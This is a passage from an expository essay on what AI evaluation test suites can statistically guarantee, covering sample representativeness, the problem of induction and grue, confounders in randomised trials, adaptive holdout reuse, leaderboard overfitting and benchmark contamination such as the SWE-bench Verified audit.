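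Replayed conversations differ from real ones because the earlier turns contain the old model's responses, and users might have replied differently to the new model. The researchers check for this by having GPT-5.4 continue some conversations that began with GPT-5.2 and others that began with GPT-5.4. They also say traditional evaluations remain crucial for stress tests and rare dangers.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider public chat collections as a substitute, since hand-written prompts may be narrow, unrepresentative or easy for a model to recognise as tests. But a public collection samples the people who used the service that published it, so a random draw from it supports a guarantee about those people. Extending that guarantee to a hospital's staff or a bank's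 customers again requires a distance or a cap.

### New uses and unforeseen users

September's prompts also differ from next year's. The company may add a tool, open in another country or sign up a hospital, and users may give a more capable assistant tasks that nobody gave the old one. Attackers will change their prompts once they learn what the assistant refuses.

The two links can be combined to show what this costs. Suppose the cap M holds for all of next year's prompts except a share η of new kinds, on which the assistant might fail every time. Then

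failure rate in use ≤ M × failure rate under Q + η.

If the company passes all 10,000 items on all 100 properties, every failure rate under Q is below about 0.08%. With M equal to 2 and 3% of prompts of new kinds, the limit for next year is 3.16%, nearly all of it from prompts that the suite did not represent. Ten times as many items from September would reduce the limit only to about 3.02%.

The company can estimate η from its own history, for example by checking what share of September's prompts were of kinds absent in the previous September. That estimate assumes use will change about as fast as before, which is doubtful just after a major release. Alternatively, the company can draw a new random sample every month after release and score it for the same 100 properties. Each sample measures the rates for that month's users, including the new ones, but only after some of them have encountered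 the failures.

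## What a sample matched on tested properties says about untested ones

The company's list has 100 properties. Six months after release, a regulator asks how often the assistant gives tax advice without saying which country the advice applies to. That property is not on the list. The suite matched real use on every feature the company checked. How the company chose the items determines whether that match is a reason to expect one on tax advice too.

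### Two claims about most samples

Suppose the population is a million logged prompts with the assistant's answers, and a sample is any 10,000 of them. A sample matches the population on a property if its rate is less than 2 percentage points from the population's rate. Two claims about such samples sound alike:

- For any property fixed in advance, most samples match the population on it.
- Most samples match the population on every property.

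The first claim is true and the second is false, although they differ only in the order of "any property" and "most samples". Similarly, if each of 100 pupils misses a different day of a 100-day term, 99 pupils attend on any given day, but no pupil attends every day.

The first claim follows from Hoeffding's bound, which holds even though no prompt can be drawn twice. The chance that a random sample misses by 2 points or more is at most 2 exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = 2 exp(−8), or 0.067%. All samples are equally likely, so this chance is the share of samples that miss. For each property, therefore, more than 99.9% of samples match.

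The second claim fails because no sample matches the population on every property. Any sample differs on the property "is in the sample", which holds for 100% of the sample but only 1% of the population. For the same reason, no suite can measure every conceivable property.

### How many properties one sample gets wrong

A property divides the million answers into those that have it and those that don't, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible properties. Any given sample is unrepresentative on fewer than 0.07% of these properties.

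We can prove this with a table that has a row for every sample, a column for every property, and a mark in each cell where the sample misses on the property. By the first claim, at most 0.067% of the cells in each column are marked, so at most 0.067% of all the cells are.

Every row also has the same number of marks. For any two samples, we can renumber the million answers so that the first sample becomes the second. The renumbering turns each property into one with the same rate in the population, and the new property's rate in the second sample equals the old one's rate in the first. The marks in the two rows therefore correspond one to one. Since all rows have equally many marks, at most 0.067% of the cells in each row are marked.

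This is little comfort, because the count gives equal weight to every property and nearly all of them are lists of answers with no pattern. More than 99.9% of the properties have a population rate between 49.8% and 50.2%, as if someone had tossed a coin for each answer. The properties that interest the company do have a pattern, and their rates can be far from 50%, as with false citations, which appear in 2.3% of answers.

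Properties that people can describe briefly are a tiny minority of all properties. Descriptions of 100 letters and spaces can pick out at most about 10^143 properties, while a given sample fails to match on more than 10^301,000. The sample could therefore fail to match on every property describable in that length and still match on more than 99.9% of all properties.

### What a random draw protects

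If the company drew its 10,000 prompts at random and kept the answers, it can score them for the tax property now. The margin is the usual 1.4 points for a single property at 95% confidence, even though nobody had thought of the property when the company drew the sample. The proof of the first claim requires only that the choice of property did not depend on which prompts came up.

The regulator's question meets that condition if it came from complaints about other products. If someone at the regulator instead read the stored answers, noticed several with this fault and then asked for the rate, the question does not meet the condition and the company needs a fresh sample.

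The way the sample is drawn keeps it representative of the population, but the company still has to score the answers for a particular failure to learn how often it occurs. All 100 tested failure rates could be close to zero while 40% of the tax answers omit the country.

A sample chosen to match real use on tested properties can still differ from it on untested ones. Suppose staff picked the 10,000 prompts from the log by hand so that the shares of each topic, language and length matched real use. They preferred clearly worded prompts, which are easier to grade, so ambiguous prompts make up 5% of the suite but 30% of use. If the assistant invents citations in 6% of answers to ambiguous prompts and 0.7% of others, the rate is about 1% on the suite and 2.3% in use, even though the suite passes every check on topic, language and length.

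The problem here is the hand-picking, and matching by itself does no harm. The company could keep drawing random samples until one matched on topic, language and length. If a tenth of all samples match, at most 0.67% of those can miss by 2 points on some other fixed property, even if every sample that misses is among them. Experimenters call a similar procedure rerandomisation, and Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, notes that it is popular in economics. But the bound weakens as the matching requirements become stricter. If only one sample in 10,000 meets them, it gives no protection, and stratified sampling is a better way to get the match.

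### The Italian census sample

Statisticians once regarded random selection and selection by matching as equally good. Zhao recounts that Arthur Bowley recommended both in a 1926 report for the International Statistical Institute. In a 1934 paper, Neyman persuaded most statisticians to prefer random selection, partly by citing a recent Italian survey that had used matching and was very inaccurate.

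By the usual account, the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a representative part of the records from an Italian census. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics were close to the national averages. They then found large differences between the sample and the whole census on other characteristics.

There are about 6 × 10^35 ways to choose 29 districts from 214. Even if only one in a billion of these samples matched on all seven characteristics, more than 10^26 would remain, and Gini and Galvani could not have used the seven averages to determine which of them also matched on an eighth.

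The case is weaker evidence for random selection than it may seem, because 29 districts is a small sample however it is chosen. With a random draw, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality for the share of districts with some feature would be about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence. The advantage of a random draw is that the statisticians would have known this margin before relying on the results.

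Neyman also objected that the matching method assumed a straight-line relationship between the matched characteristic and the one under study, which he thought often unrealistic. Suppose the company matches its suite to real use on average prompt length, which is 500 words. If the failure rate rises in a straight line with length, the suite will give the right overall rate. But suppose the assistant fails on every prompt over 5,000 words and no others, and that 9% of real prompts have 5,050 words and the rest have 50. A suite in which every prompt has 500 words matches the average but will show no failures, while the assistant fails on 9% of real prompts.

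Later statisticians made matching more robust. Zhao describes a 1973 result by Richard Royall and Jay Herson, who showed that if a sample has the same average as the population on every variable that affects the one under study, many estimates remain unbiased even when the assumed relationship has the wrong form. But the company would need to balance its suite on a different set of variables for each property.

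Experts disagree about which variables to balance, even for one subject. Zhao compares three national mental health surveys. The American survey adjusted its results for sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and how urban an area was. The German one adjusted for sex, age, marital status and employment, and the Australian one made no such adjustment.

### Using the first claim to justify induction

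Philosophers have argued over the first claim because it might answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that any justification for inferring the unobserved from the observed is circular, because our evidence that nature is uniform comes from past observations. Donald Williams in 1947 and David Stove in 1986 replied that the mathematics of sampling justifies the inference without relying on past experience.

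Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, set out the argument with ravens. Most possible sets of 1,000 ravens have roughly the same share of black birds as the whole species. So if 95% of the ravens in our set are black, we should be confident that roughly 95% of all ravens are black, just as we should expect to draw a red ball from a barrel in which 99 of the 100 balls are red.

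Critics object that the samples people observe are not random. In an example by Marcus Giaquinto, many ravens are not black, but they live in remote places and are hard to spot. The ravens people observe would then not match the species, even though most sets of ravens would.

Campbell and Franklin answer that we only need to have no reason to think a sample unrepresentative, even if we don't know that it is random. Suppose someone always takes ball number 85 from the barrel. This isn't random, but if we know nothing special about ball 85, we should still be 99% confident that it is red. They regard Giaquinto's ravens as bad luck, which is possible with any inference short of certainty.

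*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* discusses Stove's example of samples of 250,000, at least 99% of which match the population to within 1 percentage point. (Hoeffding's bound gives the same result for samples of about 26,500.) The essay argues that to be 99% confident that a particular sample matches this closely, we need good reason to think that it is as likely to be any given representative sample as any given unrepresentative one.

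Either a random draw or a random arrangement would provide such a reason. If a tube holds 100 white balls and somebody paints one black after choosing its position by lot, always taking the ball at one end is as good as drawing at random. This matters for prediction because we can never sample future cases, but their arrangement might still be random in the relevant sense.

According to the essay, when we know of no random process on either side, we can argue for equal likelihood only from the principle of indifference. This principle assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish, but we can apply it in conflicting ways. If we treat every sample as equally likely, ours is 99% likely to be representative. If we instead treat "a demon arranged for this sample to mislead us" and "no demon did" as equally likely, ours is at most 50% likely to be representative.

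The preferences of a test suite's authors can make it unrepresentative, which is a less far-fetched worry than a demon. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that this happened for a given property can be at most 90% confident that the suite matches on that property.

Even if Campbell and Franklin's sampling argument answers Hume, evaluators cannot rely on it for many test suites, because those suites don't meet the argument's own conditions. Campbell and Franklin accept that even a vague suspicion is a reason to reduce confidence, and that pollsters must stratify because opinions are known to vary between places and social groups. Requests to an assistant vary in the same way, but many benchmark authors collected whatever items were easy to get.

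The argument also concerns one property at a time. Campbell and Franklin define matching "in respect to a property F", such as colour.

### Grue and the September sample

In 1955 Nelson Goodman illustrated this restriction with an invented property, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. The same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined later.

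The company can face the same problem with prompts from September. Suppose an answer is sound if it contains no false citation. An answer has a second property if it is sound and dates from before 1 January, or is unsound and dates from 1 January or later. Both properties have a rate of 97.7% in the September sample because they apply to exactly the same answers.

Suppose the company wants to know the rates for the 12 months from September, and use is equal in each month. If the assistant stays as sound as it was in September, the second property's rate for the year is 34%. The September sample then matches the year on soundness but is off by 64 points on the second property. If the second property's rate stays at 97.7% every month, the sample is off by 64 points on soundness. So the sample must be badly unrepresentative of the year on at least one of the two properties.

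The company could fix the second property before looking at any answers, so the first claim applies to it. Most samples of the year's prompts match the year on both properties, because they include prompts from before and after 1 January. A sample drawn entirely from September isn't like most samples of the year. Indurkhya (1990) argues in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction* that whenever a sample comes from a predetermined part of a population's range, however large the sample, someone can construct a version of grue that undermines any conclusion about the whole.

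Campbell and Franklin reply to other examples of Indurkhya's. In one, someone in a sealed room full of black and white balls passes out one ball at a time, and might be using the same two repeatedly. Campbell and Franklin say these circumstances are suspicious, which is a reason not to generalise. They also say we have no reason to distrust samples from one place or period without evidence, and that experience mostly supports them, since snow, for example, is white elsewhere too.

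This reply doesn't settle the case of grue, which their paper doesn't cover. Without background knowledge, we have no more reason to doubt that the September sample matches on one property than on the other, yet it can't match on both. Appealing to experience doesn't help, because all our experience also comes from before the date.

Norton (2024), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, rejects the search for a general rule. He argues that each inductive inference is justified by facts about its particular subject, and that those facts must be true and need evidence of their own. The company might expect soundness to continue because it has no plans to change the model or its tools on 1 January. If it plans to replace the search tool that day, it loses that justification. The company can use Norton's account to decide where to look for support, but not to calculate a margin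 or error rate.

In Norton's terms, a random draw is a particularly useful background fact. If a random number generator picked the prompts without regard to their content, that fact alone supports an inference about every property fixed independently of the draw, though only for the population the prompts came from. With a hand-matched suite, the company has to establish separately for each property that the suite is balanced on whatever affects that property.

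### Indefinitely many confounders

Medical researchers have had a similar dispute about randomised trials. These trials randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo so that the groups will be alike apart from the treatment. Any other cause of the outcome, such as age or diet, is a confounder if it differs between the groups.

The philosopher John Worrall argued in 2002 that randomising cannot be relied on to balance all confounders. Each one may be very likely to balance, but there are indefinitely many, so the chance that at least one is unbalanced may be high. *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials* (Fuller, 2018) calculates that if 14 independent causes each have a 95% chance of balancing, the chance that all of them do is only 49%. Worrall called it a "quantificational fallacy" to infer that all factors probably balance because each one probably does.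 Confusing the two claims about samples is the same mistake.

The statistician Stephen Senn accepts that some confounders will be unbalanced but denies that this undermines the trial. Senn, in *Indefinite irrelevance*, points out that confounders matter only through their effect on the outcome, and that the outcome varies by a limited amount. Suppose we combine the patients' characteristics into uncorrelated factors C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which affects the outcome Y in proportion to a number k₁, k₂ and so on. The variances of uncorrelated effects add up, so

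k₁²V(C₁) + k₂²V(C₂) + … ≤ V(Y),

where V is the variance. The more factors there are, the smaller their average effect must be, just as the infinite series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1.

Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group and 10,000 independent factors affect the outcome equally. About 500 factors will be unbalanced by the usual 5% standard. But the joint effect of all 10,000 on the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.14 times the outcome's standard deviation, the same as if a single factor caused all the variation. Researchers can estimate this standard error from how much patients vary within each group, without knowing any of the factors.

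Senn illustrates this with a trial of a treatment for bed-wetting in which every patient received both the drug and a placebo at different times. Patients had about 2.2 more dry nights on the drug. Comparing each patient's results on the drug and the placebo removes every lasting difference between patients, including genetic ones, and gives a 95% interval of 0.91 to 3.43 nights. Analysing the data as if different patients had received the drug and the placebo widens the interval to between 0.24 and 4.10. The extra width allows for the thousands of unseen differences between the groups in an ordinary trial, and it is too large when those differences are balanced, as they were here.

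Researchers should adjust for an imbalance they can see. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, compares this with betting on whether a red die and a black die will total 10. If the red die has landed but nobody has seen it, the right probability is 1/12. Once the players see it, the probability becomes 0 or 1/6, and using 1/12 would be a mistake. Similarly, if legal questions make up 3% of the company's random sample but 2% of use, the company should reweight them. The margin of error already allows for features the company can't see.

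Balancing each cause is also the wrong aim, according to Fuller, because it isn't enough to make the groups comparable. Suppose a disease marker appears in everyone who has both of two proteins, and in nobody else. Half of each group has the first protein and half has the second, so both causes are balanced. But in the treated group the same half has both proteins, while in the untreated group nobody does. The marker then appears in 50% of the treated group and none of the untreated group, although the treatment did nothing.

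A test suite can match real use on each property separately and still give the wrong failure rate. For example, half the prompts might be in Finnish and half might use web search, both in the suite and in real use, but every Finnish prompt in the suite might use search while none in real use does. If the assistant fails only on Finnish prompts that use search, it will fail on half the suite and never in real use.

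Fuller argues that the groups have to balance on the share of people who have at least one complete set of causes for the outcome apart from the treatment. Each outcome has only one such share to balance, however many individual causes there are.

Martinez and Teira, in *Why Experimental Balance is Still a Reason to Randomize*, agree with Worrall that randomising does not equalise every cause, but argue that causal inference doesn't require this because researchers can compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. They also give a social reason to randomise. An experimenter who assigned treatments according to personal beliefs about which causes matter might get a more precise estimate, but colleagues with different beliefs would have little reason to accept it. A company that chooses its test suite according to its own beliefs has the same difficulty persuading a regulator.

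Randomising makes a large imbalance in the total influence of confounders unlikely, and lets researchers calculate how unlikely. Maziarz correctly defends this version of a claim that Worrall attacked, but the argument given for it in a preprint of the paper, that the total varies less as the number of confounders grows, is faulty. If the confounders are independent and equal in size, the total varies more as their number grows, and the total of four has twice the standard deviation of one. The total stays limited only because, as Senn argued, the outcome varies by a limited amount.

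### One outcome and every outcome

Senn's argument also explains why a random suite can measure the rate of false citations without a list of their causes. Thousands of features of a prompt might influence whether the assistant invents a source, but they all affect a score that is either 0 or 1, so its variance can't exceed 1/4. Hoeffding's bound uses only the score's range, so applying it doesn't require knowing the features.

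But this protects only one outcome at a time. The tax property is a second outcome and, in Fuller's terms, has its own complete sets of causes that must balance. Limiting how much one outcome can vary does not limit the number of outcomes, and each adds its own chance of error.

Worrall's multiplication therefore fails as an objection to estimating one drug's effect on one outcome, but it succeeds against the claim that a suite matches real use in every respect. If the company fixes a finite list of properties in advance, it can restore the guarantee by widening the margins according to the union bound. It can't do this for all possible properties, because they include "is in the sample", which is true of every sampled case and false of all the others.

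### Testing a suite on withheld properties

When designers select or write a suite by hand, how well it matches on properties they did not consider is an empirical question. An auditor can test this by scoring properties the designers never saw. Gini and Galvani could make this kind of check because they had the whole census. Some selected subsets of benchmarks have already failed a similar check. They estimated the overall score well but estimated separate capabilities no better than random subsets did.

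Suppose people outside the company write a list of 1,000 properties without seeing the suite, and the auditor draws 59 of them at random. The auditor scores the assistant's answers on these 59, using both the suite and 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use. By Hoeffding's bound and the union bound, all 59 rates from the random prompts are within 2 percentage points of the true rates, at 95% confidence. If every rate on the suite is within 3 points of the matching rate on the random prompts, then all 59 suite rates are within 5 points of the true rates, at the same confidence.

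If the suite were off by more than 5 points on 50 or more of the 1,000 properties, a draw of 59 would have less than a 5% chance of missing all of them. Allowing for both sources of error, the auditor can say with 90% confidence that the suite is within 5 points on more than 950 of the 1,000. This is a claim about most properties on a particular list, and it gives no assurance about any single one of the 941 that the auditor did not score.

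The test requires random prompts from real use, which would also let the company measure the rates directly. The test is still useful if the company wants to keep running the same suite on later versions of the assistant, or if an outside evaluator will have access to real prompts only once. But the result applies only to the version that the auditor tested. A later version might fail mainly on ambiguous prompts, which the suite under-represents, and the suite would then understate failures that it used to measure accurately.

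If the suite misses on 10 of the 59 properties, the auditor has direct evidence that matching on the designers' list did not carry over to other properties. The designers could then adjust the suite until it matched on those 10, but the auditor would need to draw new properties to find out whether the match on the rest had improved.

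## Whether a guarantee survives repeated use of the same suite

When a company studies a suite's results to improve its assistant, the items it studied no longer give an independent test. The same problem arises when designers adjust a suite after an auditor's check. Suppose 230 of the assistant's 10,000 answers contain a false citation. Engineers read them, change the assistant and rerun the same prompts, and only 40 answers now contain one. The rate of false citations in actual use may have fallen to 0.4%, or the engineers may have fixed little beyond the prompts they read. We can't use Hoeffding's bound to determine which, because it assumes that the assistant and the property being tested don't depend on which prompts were drawn.

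Adaptive reuse means choosing the next question or the next model change after seeing earlier results on the same suite. Nearly all AI development involves some of it, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does.

### How random guesses can score 57%

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards that exploits adaptive reuse. Suppose a suite has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and only the organiser knows the answers. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

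1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers and note each list's score.
2. Discard the lists that score below 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

A random list's score has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so the lists that score above 50% average about 50.4% on these questions. A majority vote among 500 such lists adds up their small advantages and scores about 57%. On new questions it would score 50%, because it still consists of random guesses.

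With k random lists and n questions, the apparent score exceeds the true one by an amount of order √(k/n). If the contestant had fixed 1,001 lists in advance, all their scores would be within 2.3 points of the true ones with 95% confidence, by the union bound. But the contestant fixed only the first 1,000 in advance and built the last from their scores, and the last list's score is off by 7 points.

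Engineers may try hundreds of small changes, keep those that raise the score and combine them. If most of the changes have no real effect, the engineers are unintentionally running a version of this attack, with small changes in place of random guesses.

### What adaptive questions cost

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares the sample sizes needed to answer k questions within a margin α. The table omits constants throughout, and logarithmic factors in the last three rows.

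| How the evaluator answers | Items needed, in order of size | Increase from 100 to 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact averages | ln k / α² | 1.6 times (at a 5-point margin) |
| Adaptive questions, a fresh sample for each | k / α² | 100 times |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages from one sample | k / α² | 100 times |
| Adaptive questions, averages with noise added | √k / α² | 10 times |

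So in the worst case, reusing one sample and reporting exact averages is no better than collecting a new sample for every question.

Adding noise to the scores protects the later ones. Suppose the organiser adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to each score in the guessing attack. The contestant can then barely tell which lists really scored above half, and the combined list's advantage falls from 7 points to about 1.2. The contestant would need about 37 times as many lists to restore the 7-point advantage.

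*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the general result. It uses differential privacy, which requires that changing any one item in the sample barely changes the probability of any answer. Anything an analyst works out from such answers is also differentially private, so the analyst is unlikely to reach a question that fits the sample but not the population. Bassily and colleagues later improved how the result depends on the margin, and the table shows the improved version.

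Dwork and colleagues also showed that the required sample size can grow linearly with the number of rounds of adaptivity, r, and only logarithmically with the number of questions, k. It is then of order r ln k / α². A company that scores 100 properties, changes the assistant and scores them again has asked 200 questions in two rounds.

### The reusable holdout

A second paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), turned these ideas into a procedure called Thresholdout. Suppose the company has 20,000 prompts. It gives engineers half as a development set and keeps the other half as a holdout set that only a program can read.

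1. An engineer asks a question, such as what share of answers from the newest version are correct.
2. The program calculates the share on both sets.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise added, the program returns the development figure. The engineer learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout figure with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
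5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The budget shrinks only when the engineer has overfitted, meaning the assistant now does better on the development set than it would on new prompts. An engineer who avoids overfitting can therefore keep asking questions for a very long time. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

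Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data. They gave each case 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin toss, so no attribute could predict the label. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both the training and holdout sets, then combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% when measured on an ordinary holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly predictive, the analyst could still find a useful classifier using Thresholdout.

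The experiment is more encouraging than the theorem. For 100 questions, a 5-point margin, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the constants in the proof require about 55 million holdout items, while collecting a fresh sample for each question would take only 165,900. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and ran their experiment with less noise than the proof requires. A company that also uses less noise is taking a sensible precaution, but it has no guarantee. A threshold of 4 points is also far too coarse for a false-citation rate of 2.3%.

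*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a simpler method that releases even less information. The holdout set returns only "pass" or "fail", and the analyst stops after a few passes. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the analyst receives no information that depends on the sample. The list of candidates the analyst would propose if every answer were "fail" is therefore independent of the holdout set, and the union bound applies to it.

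The company can use this as a release test. Suppose it allows at most 50 candidate versions, stops at the first that passes, and wants to show that the rate of dangerous medical advice is below 1%. To pass, a candidate must give 688 clean answers on the hidden prompts, compared with 299 if there were only one candidate. The chance of releasing a version that fails 1% of the time or more is at most 5%. The engineers never find out which prompts a candidate failed, so they have to look for faults on other data.

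### A computational barrier

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions in the worst case. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n². Adding noise already handles roughly that many, so little room for improvement remains.

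The proofs assume a hostile analyst who knows the population but not the sample. The questions work like the distinct watermarks that a film distributor puts in each customer's copy to trace leaks. Each possible item has its own pattern of yes and no across many questions, and accurate answers gradually reveal which items are in the sample. Encryption prevents the answering method from seeing how a question applies to items outside the sample. Once the analyst has identified nearly all the sampled items, they can ask about a property that is common among those items and rare elsewhere, and the method's answer will be badly wrong.

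Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² questions to find each item in a sample of n items, or about n³ for the whole sample. Steinke and Ullman found a code that exposes almost the whole sample with about n² questions in total. Both results assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Both results also require items with many features, as prompts have. Slower methods can answer exponentially many questions, but their running time grows with the number of possible items. If items have about n² features, even unlimited computing power does not help.

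For a suite of 10,000 prompts, n² is 100 million queries. The company's engineers will not make that many, and they don't know the population, so this limit should not worry them much. It does rule out a method that would let anybody query a suite forever. The ordinary practice of reporting exact scores can fail much sooner, since about 500 random lists are enough to inflate a score on 10,000 questions by 5 points.

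### Why leaderboards have often held up

In practice, reusing test suites for years has done less damage than the worst case allows. One explanation is that people ignore most of the scores they see. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard mechanism, the Ladder, applies the same idea. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a step of 1 point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the contestant makes, so the contestant learns little about the test suite. Developers who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are already doing something similar.

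The Ladder's error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k than √(k/n). The proven margin is again wide at realistic sizes, at more than 15 points for 1,000 submissions to a suite of 10,000 items, even with the best choice of step. In a simulated guessing attack, the Ladder's error was no larger than expected by chance among k random lists. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the organiser's exact scores. That competition had little overfitting, so the second test shows only that the Ladder did no harm.

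Later work found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, because each account can collect its own scores.

The best historical evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers had tested models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing images from the same sources and reusing the labelling instructions, and then tested both old and new models on these sets.

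| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet: best model on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

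The scores fell, but the rankings hardly changed. If years of tuning on the old images had given the newest models their lead, those models should have lost it on the new images. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the scores matched the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

They also argue that newer models lost less accuracy, but this depends on how one measures the drop. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's did not quite double. The preserved ranking is therefore the stronger evidence. It shows that progress on the old images was real, but doesn't rule out modest overfitting.

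*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers another reason for the result. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% expected for models with the same accuracies and independent errors. When models make the same mistakes, the union bound overstates the risk, as it does for closely related properties. On ImageNet's 50,000 images, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance, each with a margin of 1 point, and taking similarity into account allows about four times as many. The guessing attack depends on random lists making unrelated mistakes.

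The evidence from competitions is more mixed. Kaggle, which hosts many of them, shows a public leaderboard during the contest and decides the winners on a hidden set. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that comparing the public and hidden scores frequently revealed significant overfitting, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) still shows large gaps between them in some competitions. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

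*MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a benchmark for search engines. The system that led on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth, on average, in resampled rankings on private queries with the same kind of labels. With only 45 private queries, chance could explain the difference.

### Memorised items, selected scores and faulty tests

The image studies are a poor guide to how test items can influence language models. The image models learned from separate training images, so test results could influence them only through their developers' choices. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which may include the benchmark and its answers. If a model would solve 60% of a suite's tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score about 68%. No bound of order √(k/n) limits this error, because it can arise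 without the developer submitting anything. Publishing more items doesn't reduce the error if the model memorises those too.

Developers can also choose which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best score is on average about two standard errors too high. A reader who sees only the winning score can't correct for this, but one who knows the number of variants can, so the problem is much milder than the guessing attack. For 27 variants, Bonferroni's correction widens a 95% interval from ±1.96 to ±3.11 standard errors.

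In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

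That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the suite. OpenAI picked the 138 because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. If the faulty tests rejected every solution except the original programmer's, a perfect engineer could not score above about 84%. A model that had memorised the original solutions could, so a higher score on these tasks might be evidence of memorisation instead of skill.

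These problems need different remedies:

| Problem | Effect on the score | Would new items made in the same way reveal it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised items | Too high, with no limit set by suite size | Yes | Unpublished items |
| Developers adapted their choices to results | Too high, by less on larger suites | Yes | Fewer or vaguer results, or new items |
| Developers published only the best score | Too high, by a few standard errors | Yes | Disclosure of every test |
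| Items or graders are faulty | Usually too low for sound answers | No, because new items would have the same faults | Checking by experts |

### Comparing old items with a fresh draw

The most direct evidence for a particular suite is the gap between a model's score on the old items and its score on new items drawn by the same procedure. Recht and colleagues divide this gap into parts due to adaptation to the old items, differences between the two populations, and chance in the new sample. Only the adaptation part, which would also include memorisation, shows that the old score is no longer valid.

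Chance is the easiest part to deal with. If a model scores about 80% on two sets of 10,000 items each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.1 points. If it scores about 70% on two sets of 500 tasks each, the margin is 5.7 points. A suite the size of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, can therefore detect heavy memorisation but not a modest advantage.

Differences between the populations are harder to remove. Recht and colleagues tried to copy the original procedures and still got harder images. They note that a better design would be to collect one large set, split it at random and hide one half for several years. Any gap beyond chance between scores on the two halves must then come from what developers or models learned from the published half.

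If half the suite wasn't kept secret, evaluators can compare a recent model with models finished before the suite was published. Suppose the older models score 8 points lower on newly written items, while the recent model scores 15 points lower. The extra 7 points suggest memorisation or adaptation. But harder items don't lower every model's score equally, as the CIFAR-10 drops of 2.9 to 12.5 points show, so evaluators need older models with scores similar to the recent model's.

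### Private and rotating suites

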